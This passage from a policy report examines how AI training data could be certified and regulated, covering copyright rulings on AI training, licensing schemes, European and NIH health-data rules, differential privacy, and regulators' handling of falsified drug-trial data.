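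The public random number stops a sponsor from drawing several samples and reporting the best, which the Chinese test does not prevent. However, a sponsor could change one comma after a bad result, which would create a new hash and allow a new sample. To prevent this, the certifier would have to link versions of the same dataset and count earlier failures. *SIEVE* was still a research plan in October 2025, and it suits only questions that a program answers the same way every time. Software can confirm that a licence file exists, but it cannot confirm that the person who uploaded it owned the code.

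The same limit applies to *SetGo*, a tool from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that scores the records of scientific datasets. Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer (2026) report that a climate dataset's score rose from 57% to 91% after a scientist supplied an identifier, a licence and a source. The measurements had not changed, and the tool accepted the licence information without verifying it. Its developers present it as a way to find and fill gaps, and do not claim that it establishes absolute quality.

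### Competent and independent certifiers

Guha and colleagues doubt that governments could quickly staff a large system of AI audits, noting that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went to work in government. Certifying copyright clearance would depend less on AI specialists than on people who can read contracts and trace copyright owners, but checking what a developer actually trained on would need both kinds of expertise.

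Trained assessors can also disagree. In a study that Guha and colleagues cite, health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to record a major violation. More training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial. Precise standards also help, but they take time to write. American work on automated fingerprint matching began in 1967, but a standard for describing fingerprint ridges did not follow until 1986. Having one engineer take part in writing standards can cost a company over $300,000 a year, which gives large companies more say in the standards they will have to meet.

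An assessor's independence depends heavily on who pays and who sets the questions. HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised a civil rights audit whose scope it seems to have restricted, and people had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report. Pymetrics, another hiring company, framed the questions its auditors asked. A dataset holder could similarly limit an audit by submitting only its licensed files, then advertise the result as if it covered everything. To prevent this, the certificate should state what share of the training data the assessor saw.

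Under both *SIEVE* and the usual commercial model, the dataset holder or another sponsor pays for the assessment. In experiments, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from government funds rather than by the companies they audited. A public fund could collect fees from dataset holders and assign certifiers at random, so that no certifier would lose a client by reporting a failure.

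Certifiers also need oversight. American accounting firms answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created after the Enron scandal. The Board reviewed over 800 audits in 2022 and expected to find deficiencies in about 40% of them. Guha and colleagues cite research showing that its inspections improve audits, so the high deficiency rate is partly a result of the scrutiny. Dataset certification has no comparable supervisor, and its certifiers would start with poorer records than a company's accounts.

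A compulsory certificate could also strengthen the largest developers, because a fixed fee matters less to them than to a university or a small archive. Guha and colleagues make this point about licences for AI systems, which established companies can afford more easily than new ones. For datasets, a fee that rose with the holder's revenue would reduce the problem, but small holders would still have to pay for the record-keeping.

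## Copyright: the copied dataset, the licence and the trained model

A certificate that a developer cleared the rights in its data is worth paying for only if uncleared data is a legal problem in itself, as it often is in copyright law. Judges in AI cases have had to decide whether the developer acquired and copied the dataset lawfully, whether training on it was lawful, and whether the finished model is a copy of the works. A developer can win on one of these points and lose on another.

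### Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, mostly from Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and chose books from that library for training.

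American judges weigh four factors when they decide whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco applied these factors separately to each kind of copy.

| Copies | Fair use? | Alsup's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made to train models | Yes | Training used the books to build something very different from a book |
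| Scans of purchased books | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for, and the company did not pass the scans on |
| Pirated books kept in the library | No | Anthropic meant to keep them indefinitely, even if it never trained on them, and each download replaced a purchase |

The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, which helped Anthropic defend its training. Alsup found the training to be fair use even assuming, for the sake of argument, that the models had kept compressed copies of the books. He thought complaining that AI-written books would compete with human ones was no better than complaining that schools teach children to write well. But he held that buying a book later would not cancel the liability for having pirated it.

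Anthropic was therefore due to face trial over the pirated library in December 2025. Damages could have reached $150,000 per work, or more than $70 billion in total, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. The parties settled in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

Her reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works before lawyers' fees and costs, which is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. At $20 each, one copy of every work would have cost less than $10 million. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the works.

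Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, both originals and copies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). It doesn't have to delete any models. Some authors asked for models to be deleted, and others wanted a licensing scheme or an end to training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. Authors gave up claims about past piracy and copying for training, but kept any claims about what the models had produced and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

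News reports, including Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), described the books as material used to train Claude. But in the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. If that is true, the company is paying $1.5 billion over files that none of its commercial products learned from. (The statement doesn't cover models it kept for internal use.)

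The settlement money went to only some of the people whose books Anthropic had taken. To qualify, a book needed a standard commercial identifier and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which lets the owner claim fixed damages without proving a loss. The number of qualifying works equals about 7% of the seven million pirated copies, although those copies included duplicates. Several Italian publishers were among those who objected to the terms. Owners of unlisted books can still sue, but without registration an American lawsuit over one book is rarely worth its cost.

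### How other American judges have ruled

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Like Alsup, he ruled for the developer on training, but he disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. He treated the downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose, so he did not find the pirated copies unlawful on their own.

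Chhabria was also much less sympathetic to training in general. A model that never repeats a sentence from a romance novel can still produce thousands of competing romances, and he thought this "market dilution" would often make unlicensed training illegal. He dismissed Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because no child can produce books at that rate. The thirteen authors lost because they had presented almost no evidence of dilution, and because tests could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books. Their separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them survived the ruling.

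A developer therefore can't be sure whether keeping pirated books is a separate wrong, even in one courthouse. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above both judges, might have resolved the question, but the Anthropic settlement ended that case before the court could rule. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the Third Circuit in Philadelphia instead became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use.

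That case concerned ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search engine for legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an established rival whose editors write "headnotes", short statements of the points of law in each judgment. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor's staff turned thousands of headnotes into questions. The search engine showed users only passages from judgments, which are not protected by copyright, and never showed them the headnotes.

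On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled against ROSS over 2,243 headnotes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS's use was unfair because its purpose was very similar and ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026), the infringement was the copying of protected material to build training data. ROSS lost even though its output was harmless. A contractor had done the copying, but ROSS accepted responsibility for it on appeal.

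Rights holders and their critics read the decision differently. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, expects the court's reasoning to carry over to chatbots (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright can't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That rule plausibly applies to a headnote that closely follows a judge's sentence.

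The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though lawyers expect to test how far the ruling extends. The competition between ROSS and Westlaw was unusually direct. A general chatbot doesn't replace any one novel, but a model that answers questions about today's news might well replace a newspaper. The next major test is the case authors and newspapers brought against OpenAI. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers*, reports that the music industry filed a brief in that case because its own lawsuits depend on the same question.

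### Europe's mining exception

The EU has no general fair use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rights holders can't refuse. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including profit, if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. An opt-out for online material should be machine-readable, for example an instruction to crawlers in a file on the website. Miners relying on Article 4 may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires.

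These rules govern copying, so a company that ignores a valid opt-out infringes copyright when it saves the page, whether or not it ever trains a model. A company that mines pirated books also infringes, because it lacks lawful access. A European court could therefore reach Alsup's result on the pirated library without considering fair use.

In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a copy made to build a dataset, not over any model. LAION, a non-profit, had published a list of links and descriptions for 5.85 billion images. To build the list, it had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's site and checked that it matched its description. A Hamburg court found the download lawful under the research exception in September 2024, and the appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, banned automated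 copying, but the appeals judges did not think this counted as machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy.

The opt-out can also easily fail in practice. A novelist can block crawlers on her own website but not on every site that quotes or reposts her chapters. Adding an opt-out in March doesn't make a January copy unlawful. She will rarely be able to tell from the summaries that current disclosure laws require whether anyone respected her opt-out.

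### Does a model contain copies?

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Users who simply asked for the lyrics received them largely intact. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole.

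The judges disagreed. They found that the lyrics were too long and distinctive to appear by chance, so the models must have memorised them. In their view, a work spread across parameters as probabilities can still be a copy, as long as someone can make it perceptible again. The court accepted that the mining exception could cover copies made while preparing a dataset, but not the lyrics inside the models, because storing a whole song goes beyond extracting information about it and interferes with the songwriter's ability to sell it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who had asked for them. OpenAI disputed the ruling, which was open to appeal.

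A week earlier, in London, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had decided that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was not a copy of the photographs used to train it. Getty Images, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It kept its claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy". Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

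Smith accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, such as a file of model weights. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the weights did not contain Getty's photographs and never had. Training had changed the weights without storing the pictures in them. (Getty did win a limited trademark claim, because early versions sometimes reproduced its watermarks.)

The two courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. GEMA showed that the model could produce its lyrics. Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs, but that a model made by copying should count as an infringing copy anyway. Stable Diffusion's weights take up about two bytes for each training image, so it can't have kept most of them. A model is much more likely to memorise popular lyrics, because they appear on hundreds of websites. A sensible reading of both judgments is that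 a model may contain copies of some works and not of others, so each claim would depend on tests of that model.

A Munich court has since gone further. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, reports that GEMA later won against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The court compared memorisation in a model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original recording but still counts as a copy. Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in London in November 2026. The hearing covers only part of the dispute, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. A ruling on imported models would not decide whether training in Britain is lawful.

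### Models trained abroad

Copyright is territorial, so British law governs copying in Britain. A developer that scrapes and trains in another country usually does not infringe British copyright, however many British books it uses. If the model is then brought into Britain, how much protection those books have depends on whether the model contains copies of them.

If the Munich approach is right, a company that stores such a model on a German server makes new copies in Germany, and songwriters can ask a German court to stop it even if the training was lawful where it happened. On Smith's approach, the same company can train wherever the law is most permissive, and importing the model into Britain would not infringe copyright. British rights holders would have to base their claims on infringing outputs, which developers can reduce with filters. A national rule about training data would then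 mostly bind companies that train in that country, and would give them a reason to train elsewhere.

Keeping the weights abroad and letting Germans use the model over the internet may not avoid the problem. In the Suno case, the Munich court treated offering the model as communicating the songs to the public, which is a separate infringement from copying them. It also ruled on the training in the United States, after finding that German law on collecting societies allowed GEMA to bring that claim in Germany. It decided that American fair use did not protect Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs. Few courts have been willing to judge foreign training under foreign law, and an American court might have decided the fair use question differently.

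The AI Act's copyright duties are also meant to apply to models trained outside the EU. A model's outputs can create liability whatever the legal status of the model itself. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court thinks Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

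### Licensing at scale

A developer that wants to avoid these disputes can pay for permission. Individual deals suit owners with large catalogues, such as News Corp, but they can also work for single books. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors an optional deal with a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, that paid $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher. The $5,000 is more than the $3,000 Anthropic agreed to pay for each pirated book, although HarperCollins chose the titles and its deal covered future use. Licensing seven million books at $5,000 each would cost $35 billion.

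Finding the owners adds to the cost, though less than developers sometimes suggest. In the Anthropic case, the administrator sent notices to almost 595,000 possible owners and reached someone for 99.5% of the works. The US District Court for the Northern District of California put the administrator's expenses at about $15 million, or $31 per work. That is tolerable when each work earns $3,000, but it would exceed a $5 licence fee for a blog post, whose owner is usually harder to find.

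A collective licence spreads these costs. Songwriters authorise a society such as GEMA to license their work, and a developer signs one contract for the whole repertoire. Since September 2024, GEMA has offered AI companies a licence that costs 30% of the net income from their music generators, subject to a minimum fee, plus a further share when people later use the generated music. The society would divide the money among its members. Its lawsuits give companies a reason to negotiate, but the licence covers only the works that GEMA represents, and a company can refuse it and risk a lawsuit.

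India is considering a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, but would require them to pay for it. Rights holders could not opt out. A committee appointed by the government's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published the plan for comment in December 2025. Developers would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue from the resulting AI systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. They would owe nothing until they earned money from a system, but they would also have to pay for commercial models they had already trained. A central body would collect the payments and pass them to a society for each kind of work. Authors who did not belong to a society could register their works to receive a share.

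| | Individual deal | GEMA's collective licence | India's compulsory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A developer that agrees terms with an owner | A music AI company that accepts the licence | Every developer that sells a system trained on copyrighted works |
| Base | A fixed sum or whatever the parties negotiate | 30% of net income, with a minimum | A percentage of worldwide revenue, not yet set |
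| Division | By contract, such as half each for author and publisher | Among GEMA's members | Between societies for each kind of work, then among rights holders |
| Can an owner refuse? | Yes | Yes, by not joining or by withdrawing rights | No |
| Status | In use | On offer since 2024 | A proposal that requires a change to the Copyright Act |

The Indian plan has a practical advantage for authors: because payment depends on revenue, they need not prove that a developer used a particular book, which is often the hardest part of a copyright claim. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a mining exception with an opt-out. Writers who don't want AI companies to use their work at any price object that the plan doesn't let them refuse.

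A charge on worldwide revenue is also hard to defend if other countries copy it. Twenty countries that each took 2% would together take 40% of a developer's revenue. A developer that gave its model away would pay nothing, even if other companies made large profits from it. The rule still requires lawful access, so a company that kept a pirated library would remain liable for it.

Whoever collects the money then has to divide it. Suppose a small developer earns $5 million from a model, the rate is 2%, and only a novelist, a newspaper and a lyricist have registered works. The pool is $100,000, which leaves $90,000 to divide among the three after administrative costs of 10%.

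| Rights holder | Works | Total words | Equal payment per work | Equal payment per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 10 novels | 900,000 | $450 | $28,652 |
| Newspaper | 1,900 articles | 1,900,000 | $85,500 | $60,488 |
| Lyricist | 90 songs | 27,000 | $4,050 | $860 |

Paying per work gives a novel the same amount as a news item, and paying per word gives a song almost nothing. If the central body gave each kind of work a third of the pool, the lyricist would receive $30,000, more than seven times as much as under either of the other two methods. None of these methods measures how much a work improved the model. The Anthropic settlement avoided having to compare different kinds of work because it covered only books, so an equal share for each was easy to defend. Authors and publishers still had to divide each share, by default percentages or under their contracts, and the court appointed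 a special master to settle disputes.

### Permission to train and control of the model

*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) argues that artists' groups that manage their own data may secure a licence that pays everyone fairly and still have no say over the model. It separates three layers at which a group can exercise control: storage (who holds the files and can open them), circulation (the terms on which the files move, including payment, credit and withdrawal) and learning (who may train a model and who controls the resulting model). In the paper's examples, artists have secured control of storage and circulation, but at the learning layer they can only agree to training or refuse it.

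Their main example is the Choral Data Trust, set up with the Serpentine gallery in London. For *The Call*, an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, fifteen British choirs recorded a dataset specifically for training AI. The project appointed a data steward and worked with lawyers on rules for managing the recordings, and outside partners trained models on the dataset. Few datasets have better evidence of consent. Yet the choirs don't decide who may adapt the models, on what terms they circulate, or what happens to them after the exhibition.

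The same gap appears in the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed after their gallery dissolved in 2023. Each studio keeps its own archive, and the members vote every quarter on how to run the trust. An artist can withdraw a work from the archive, but has no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model already trained on it. Perry and colleagues want rules on credit, adaptation and withdrawal to apply to trained models as well as data, but acknowledge that withdrawal after training is an unsolved problem.

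Their evidence is a handful of art projects, and they propose principles without testing them. A group of fifteen choirs could also solve part of the problem by contract. It could license the recordings for one model, forbid the developer to pass that model on, and require the developer to retire it on a fixed date. But contracts bind only the people who sign them. If someone leaked the model, the choirs could use copyright against its new holder only if the model contained copies of their singing. A Munich court might agree that it did if the choirs could get recognisable recordings out of it. Under Smith's ruling, they would probably have no copyright claim to the model.

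## Health data: permits, quality labels and inspections

The choirs in *The Call* could decide who used their recordings but had little say over the models trained on them. Health authorities have had to decide whether control over patients' records extends to models trained on those records, and their rules in both Europe and the United States now cover the trained model as well as the data. In medicine, data has also long been inspected separately from the product it supports.

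### Who can use European health records

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a system for reusing medical records, test results, genetic data and similar material. Each country must appoint at least one "health data access body" to decide who gets a permit. Once the body grants a permit, hospitals, registries and other holders must supply the data. Individual researchers and very small companies are exempt from this duty unless their country decides otherwise. The permit therefore opens up data that holders might have kept to themselves, whereas the pathogen data levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would mainly restrict access.

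Any person or organisation can apply to use the data, but only public bodies may use it for public health work, policymaking or official statistics. Companies and universities can apply to use it for teaching, improving care or scientific research. The law counts product development and the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms as research, as long as the work contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, medicines or devices. A company that wanted doctors' notes only to make a general chatbot more fluent would probably not qualify.

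Permit holders may not use the data for advertising, for developing harmful products such as weapons or tobacco, or for decisions that harm people, such as refusing them a job or raising their insurance premiums.

### From application to exported model

Suppose a Portuguese company wants to train a program that warns doctors when a patient's kidneys are likely to fail. It applies for the records of 400,000 patients at eight hospitals. The application names every employee who would see the data, explains how patients would benefit, and lists the records and years the company needs. It must also say why anonymous data would not be enough, in this case because the program has to follow each patient's blood tests over several years.

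The access body checks the company's expertise and safeguards, and whether the company needs all the data it requested. It might allow the blood tests but remove the postcodes. It must publish the application and its decision.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months, or 6 if necessary |
| The hospitals deliver the records | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
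| The access body makes them available to the company | 2 months, unless it sets a longer period |
| The company publishes its results | 18 months after it finishes processing the data |
| Deletion of the records | 6 months after the permit expires |

The company could wait 8 months for its data, or 14 with both extensions. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more.

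TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project writing guidance for the new system, explains that each hospital extracts only the records the permit covers. A code then replaces each patient's name. Each patient's code is different under every permit, so that the company can't match its records with those from another project.

The company never receives a copy of the data. Its staff work in a "secure processing environment" instead. *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) describes this environment from the user's side. Staff log in with at least two forms of identification, can't install software themselves, and may not use mobile phones or record the screen. The system logs everything they do. Some environments may lack the specialised chips that training needs, so the company should check this before it applies.

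Exporting the trained model is the hardest step. Users may download only non-personal data, and Schlünder and colleagues describe permitted exports as anonymised, aggregate results. A table of averages clearly qualifies, but a model's parameters might contain details of individual patients. Yet the law expressly allows companies to train algorithms, and this permission would be of little commercial use if they could not export any models.

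TEHDAS2's *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation* (2026), which is non-binding, says that the company must reduce the privacy risks and that the access body has the final responsibility for ensuring that an exported model doesn't leak personal information. Both must consider what someone could extract from the model file and, if the model is generative, what its outputs could reveal. If a model is too large to assess directly, the company should train it on anonymised data or use a technique such as differential privacy.

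Differential privacy limits how much one patient can affect the result. During training, the program caps the influence of each patient's records on the parameters and adds random noise to every adjustment. For any set *S* of possible models, the guarantee is

P(model in *S*, with the patient) ≤ *e*^ε × P(model in *S*, without the patient) + δ,

and it also holds with the two cases swapped. Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a lower ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1, including a patient can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. The guarantee has to cover all of a patient's records together. If it covers only single records and a patient has ten, the factor rises to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, which protects almost nobody.

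More noise also makes the model less accurate. TEHDAS2 therefore advises comparing the private model with an ordinary one inside the secure environment before export. The comparison matters for the kidney program because patients with rare diseases have few similar cases in the data, and noise can hide the patterns in those cases.

Finland's permit authority, Findata, publishes criteria for checking results that include machine learning models. But TEHDAS2 lists common European privacy criteria among the unsolved problems, so two countries could reach different decisions about the same model. If the access body refused the export, the company could still use the model inside the environment to produce aggregate results, but doctors could not use it in patient care.

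### Fees, penalties and gaps

The access body must estimate its fees before it issues a permit, and the applicant can then withdraw. Fees can cover assessing the application, hospitals' work preparing records, and use of the secure processing environment, including checks on exports. They must be proportionate to these costs, so a company pays no more for records that lead to a very profitable model. Countries can charge universities, public bodies and very small companies less.

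Using the data for a banned purpose, taking personal data out of the environment or trying to identify patients can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, the maximum is €10 million or 2%. The access body can also revoke a permit and exclude the user for up to five years. It can fine hospitals for each day they deliver data late.

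None of this has been tested, because most of the rules on reusing data apply only from 26 March 2029. The rules for genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts apply from March 2031.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but an opt-out doesn't affect permits that the access body has already issued. Someone who opts out the day after the kidney company gets its permit could stay in its dataset for up to 20 years. The law also lets countries override opt-outs for certain public bodies that can't get the data another way.

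The European Union's ban on harmful uses may also leave a gap, because it is worded to cover health data obtained through a permit. If an insurer bought the exported kidney model and ran it on its own customers' blood tests, it could argue that it was using no data obtained that way. The access body could attach conditions to the permit, but these bind the permit holder and may not bind a later buyer.

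### The quality and utility label

The same law introduces a label that lets applicants check a dataset's quality before they pay for it. The label is compulsory for datasets collected with public funding and optional for the rest. It covers documentation, technical quality (such as completeness and accuracy), the holder's procedures for managing quality, the population and period represented, the time needed to supply the data, and any merging with other datasets.

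The holder applies the label itself, so the label is closer to a datasheet than to an independent certificate. But the holder must give the access body enough documentation to verify it, and the body can revoke the label if it is wrong. The label therefore has more force than the dataset descriptions on Hugging Face.

Even a dataset that meets none of the quality requirements stays available in the system, with the lowest rating. This makes sense for research, since a messy register of a rare disease may be the only one that exists. But the label won't improve the data unless holders care about the rating. According to an answer in TMF's *EHDS* (2026), a German research association's record of a consultation, the law does not oblige anyone to harmonise or curate datasets. The Commission still has to set the label's technical details, taking account of Article 10 of the AI Act.

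### The American rule on genomic models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps many human genomes under "controlled access", so researchers need approval to use them for a specific project. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies any generative model trained on this data, including its parameters, as a "data derivative". Approved researchers may train such models if NIH agrees to that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users and may not keep them after the project closes. They also may not paste the data into a public chatbot.

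NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* explains that the restriction exists because models may memorise and leak the underlying data. It describes the restriction as a temporary pause and asks how to protect the data in future. In a further notice that December, NIH (2025) proposed common requirements for research data about people, along with changes to its genomic data policy.

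| | European Health Data Space | NIH rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive the model? | Anyone, after the access body approves its export | Only collaborators who are approved users |
| What if tests find no leak? | The model can leave | The restriction still applies |
| What happens when the project ends? | The company keeps an exported model | The researcher must give up the model or renew the project |

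NIH's approach is much simpler to apply, because nobody has to prove whether a model has memorised a genome. It also protects people against extraction methods that nobody has invented yet. But other scientists can't check or build on a model unless they get approval too, even if the model reveals nothing about anyone. Testing models before export would be better for science if the tests were reliable. Until they are, a temporary ban is defensible for genomes, since people can't change their DNA after a leak and they share much of it with their relatives.

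NIH can also see less than a European authority can. Many approved NIH users hold the data on their own institution's computers, where NIH would struggle to notice someone copying a model. The European environment keeps both the records and the unapproved model inside it.

### Inspecting the data behind medicines

To sell a generic medicine, a company usually has to show that it is "bioequivalent" to the original, meaning that it delivers the same amount of active substance to the body. Volunteers take both versions, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood over several hours. Manufacturers often hire an outside firm to run the study. Inspectors can visit that firm and check the reported results against the original records without testing the tablets.

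Inspectors can detect a problem from the data alone. People absorb and clear a drug at different rates, so two volunteers should not have almost identical concentration curves. The FDA found 16 such pairs in data from Synchron Research Services, an Indian testing firm. The firm argued that the differences within 14 of the pairs were significant, but the agency replied that this analysis was inconsistent with the firm's own procedure for repeat measurements. In another letter, the FDA pointed out that the recipient's own software had flagged three of the four pairs of overlapping curves at issue.

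The largest European case began when French inspectors visited a GVK Biosciences site in Hyderabad, India, and found that staff had manipulated electrocardiograms in studies of generic medicines over at least five years. Electrocardiograms monitor volunteers' hearts and don't measure how much of a drug reaches the blood. But the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences* (2015) explains that the manipulation was so systematic, and involved so many staff, that it cast doubt on all the site's data.

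The agency recommended suspending about 700 products, counting each form and strength separately. Around 300 others stayed on sale because their makers had enough evidence from elsewhere. Companies asked the agency to re-examine seven medicines, and it cleared one, a blood pressure tablet. The European Commission made the recommendations binding in July 2015.

Spanish inspectors found serious problems at Synapse Labs, in Pune, in November 2020 and again in November 2022, including irregular study data, inadequate documentation and poor computer systems, according to EMA's *CHMP List of questions* (2023). EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) reports that over 400 medicines were affected and that only about 35 of them had enough other evidence. One more passed on re-examination. The rest were suspended until their makers produced new data, or were not authorised if their application relied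 solely on Synapse. The Commission issued its final decision on 24 May 2024, according to EMA's *Synapse* (2024).

In both cases, the agency acted because nobody could trust the data meant to show that the medicines worked. It had no evidence that they were harmful or ineffective. National authorities could make exceptions for critical medicines without suitable alternatives. After the GVK decision, the makers of these medicines had 12 months to supply new data. After the Synapse decision, countries could postpone a suspension for up to two years, but companies had to submit the data within one year.

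These cases show that a regulator can act on bad data across hundreds of products without waiting for injuries. But the process can be slow. Three and a half years passed between the first Synapse inspection and the final decision.

A bioequivalence study is evidence about a tablet, so the closest equivalent in AI to a falsified study is a falsified test result. Training data is more like an ingredient, and a regulator that distrusts it can also test the finished model. The cases therefore give more direct support for inspecting a developer's test data than for banning a model because of flaws in its training data.

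### Data rules for AI medical devices

The FDA applies its data requirements when it decides whether to approve a product. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked makers of AI-enabled devices to explain where their training and test data came from, how they cleaned it, who labelled it and what expertise the labellers had. It also asked them to show that the data represents the patients who will use the device in age, sex, race and severity of disease, and to keep the test data independent, for example by taking it from different hospitals, so that the program can't score well by recognising one hospital's scanner. Such guidance doesn't bind companies, but a poor explanation can delay an application or cause it to be rejected.

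Regulators clear the device rather than its training data because the risks depend on what the device is for. The same 50,000 chest X-rays could train a program that moves patients with a collapsed lung to the front of the queue or one that measures the size of the heart. If the images showed plenty of healthy hearts but very few collapsed lungs, they could be adequate for measuring hearts but dangerous for prioritizing patients. Most AI devices reach the American market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and a dataset can't be compared in this way because it has no medical use of its own.

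A hospital that sells X-rays for training doesn't need FDA clearance, and a company that stores them without making a device has no duty to describe them to the FDA. Retraining a program on new images may require a new clearance unless the FDA approved the change in advance. The maker's plan for such a change describes how it will collect the new data and test the updated program, so in practice the agency regulates datasets before they exist.

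Guidance on the datasets themselves comes mainly from researchers. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published the STANDING Together recommendations, which they developed with more than 350 people from 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Under the recommendations, dataset makers should say which groups are missing and why, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and what biases they know of. Users should identify the groups at risk of harm in their application and check how well the product works for those groups.

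For years, many American laboratories used a formula that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16% for the same blood result. Medical societies recommended dropping the adjustment in 2021. A model trained on the older estimates could warn doctors about Black patients too late. An inspector who sampled the records would find nothing odd, because each number follows the formula correctly, so the documentation has to specify which formula the laboratory used.

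Public reporting falls far short of these recommendations. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined public documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in their studies, and 81.6% did not give their ages. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed a nearly identical group of 691 devices and found that 53.3% of the summaries omitted the size of the training sample. These gaps mean that a hospital choosing between two products usually can't compare their data, though the FDA may have seen much more than it published when it cleared them. Both reviews cover devices from before the 2025 draft guidance.

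### Holders, records and a gate before sale

Permits work for hospital records because each hospital is easy to identify and usually holds the only full copy. An access body knows whom to ask, and a company that loses its permit loses access to the data. If an authority revoked a developer's permit to use Common Crawl, it could not take back the copies, so permits would suit scarce, specialised data better than web text.

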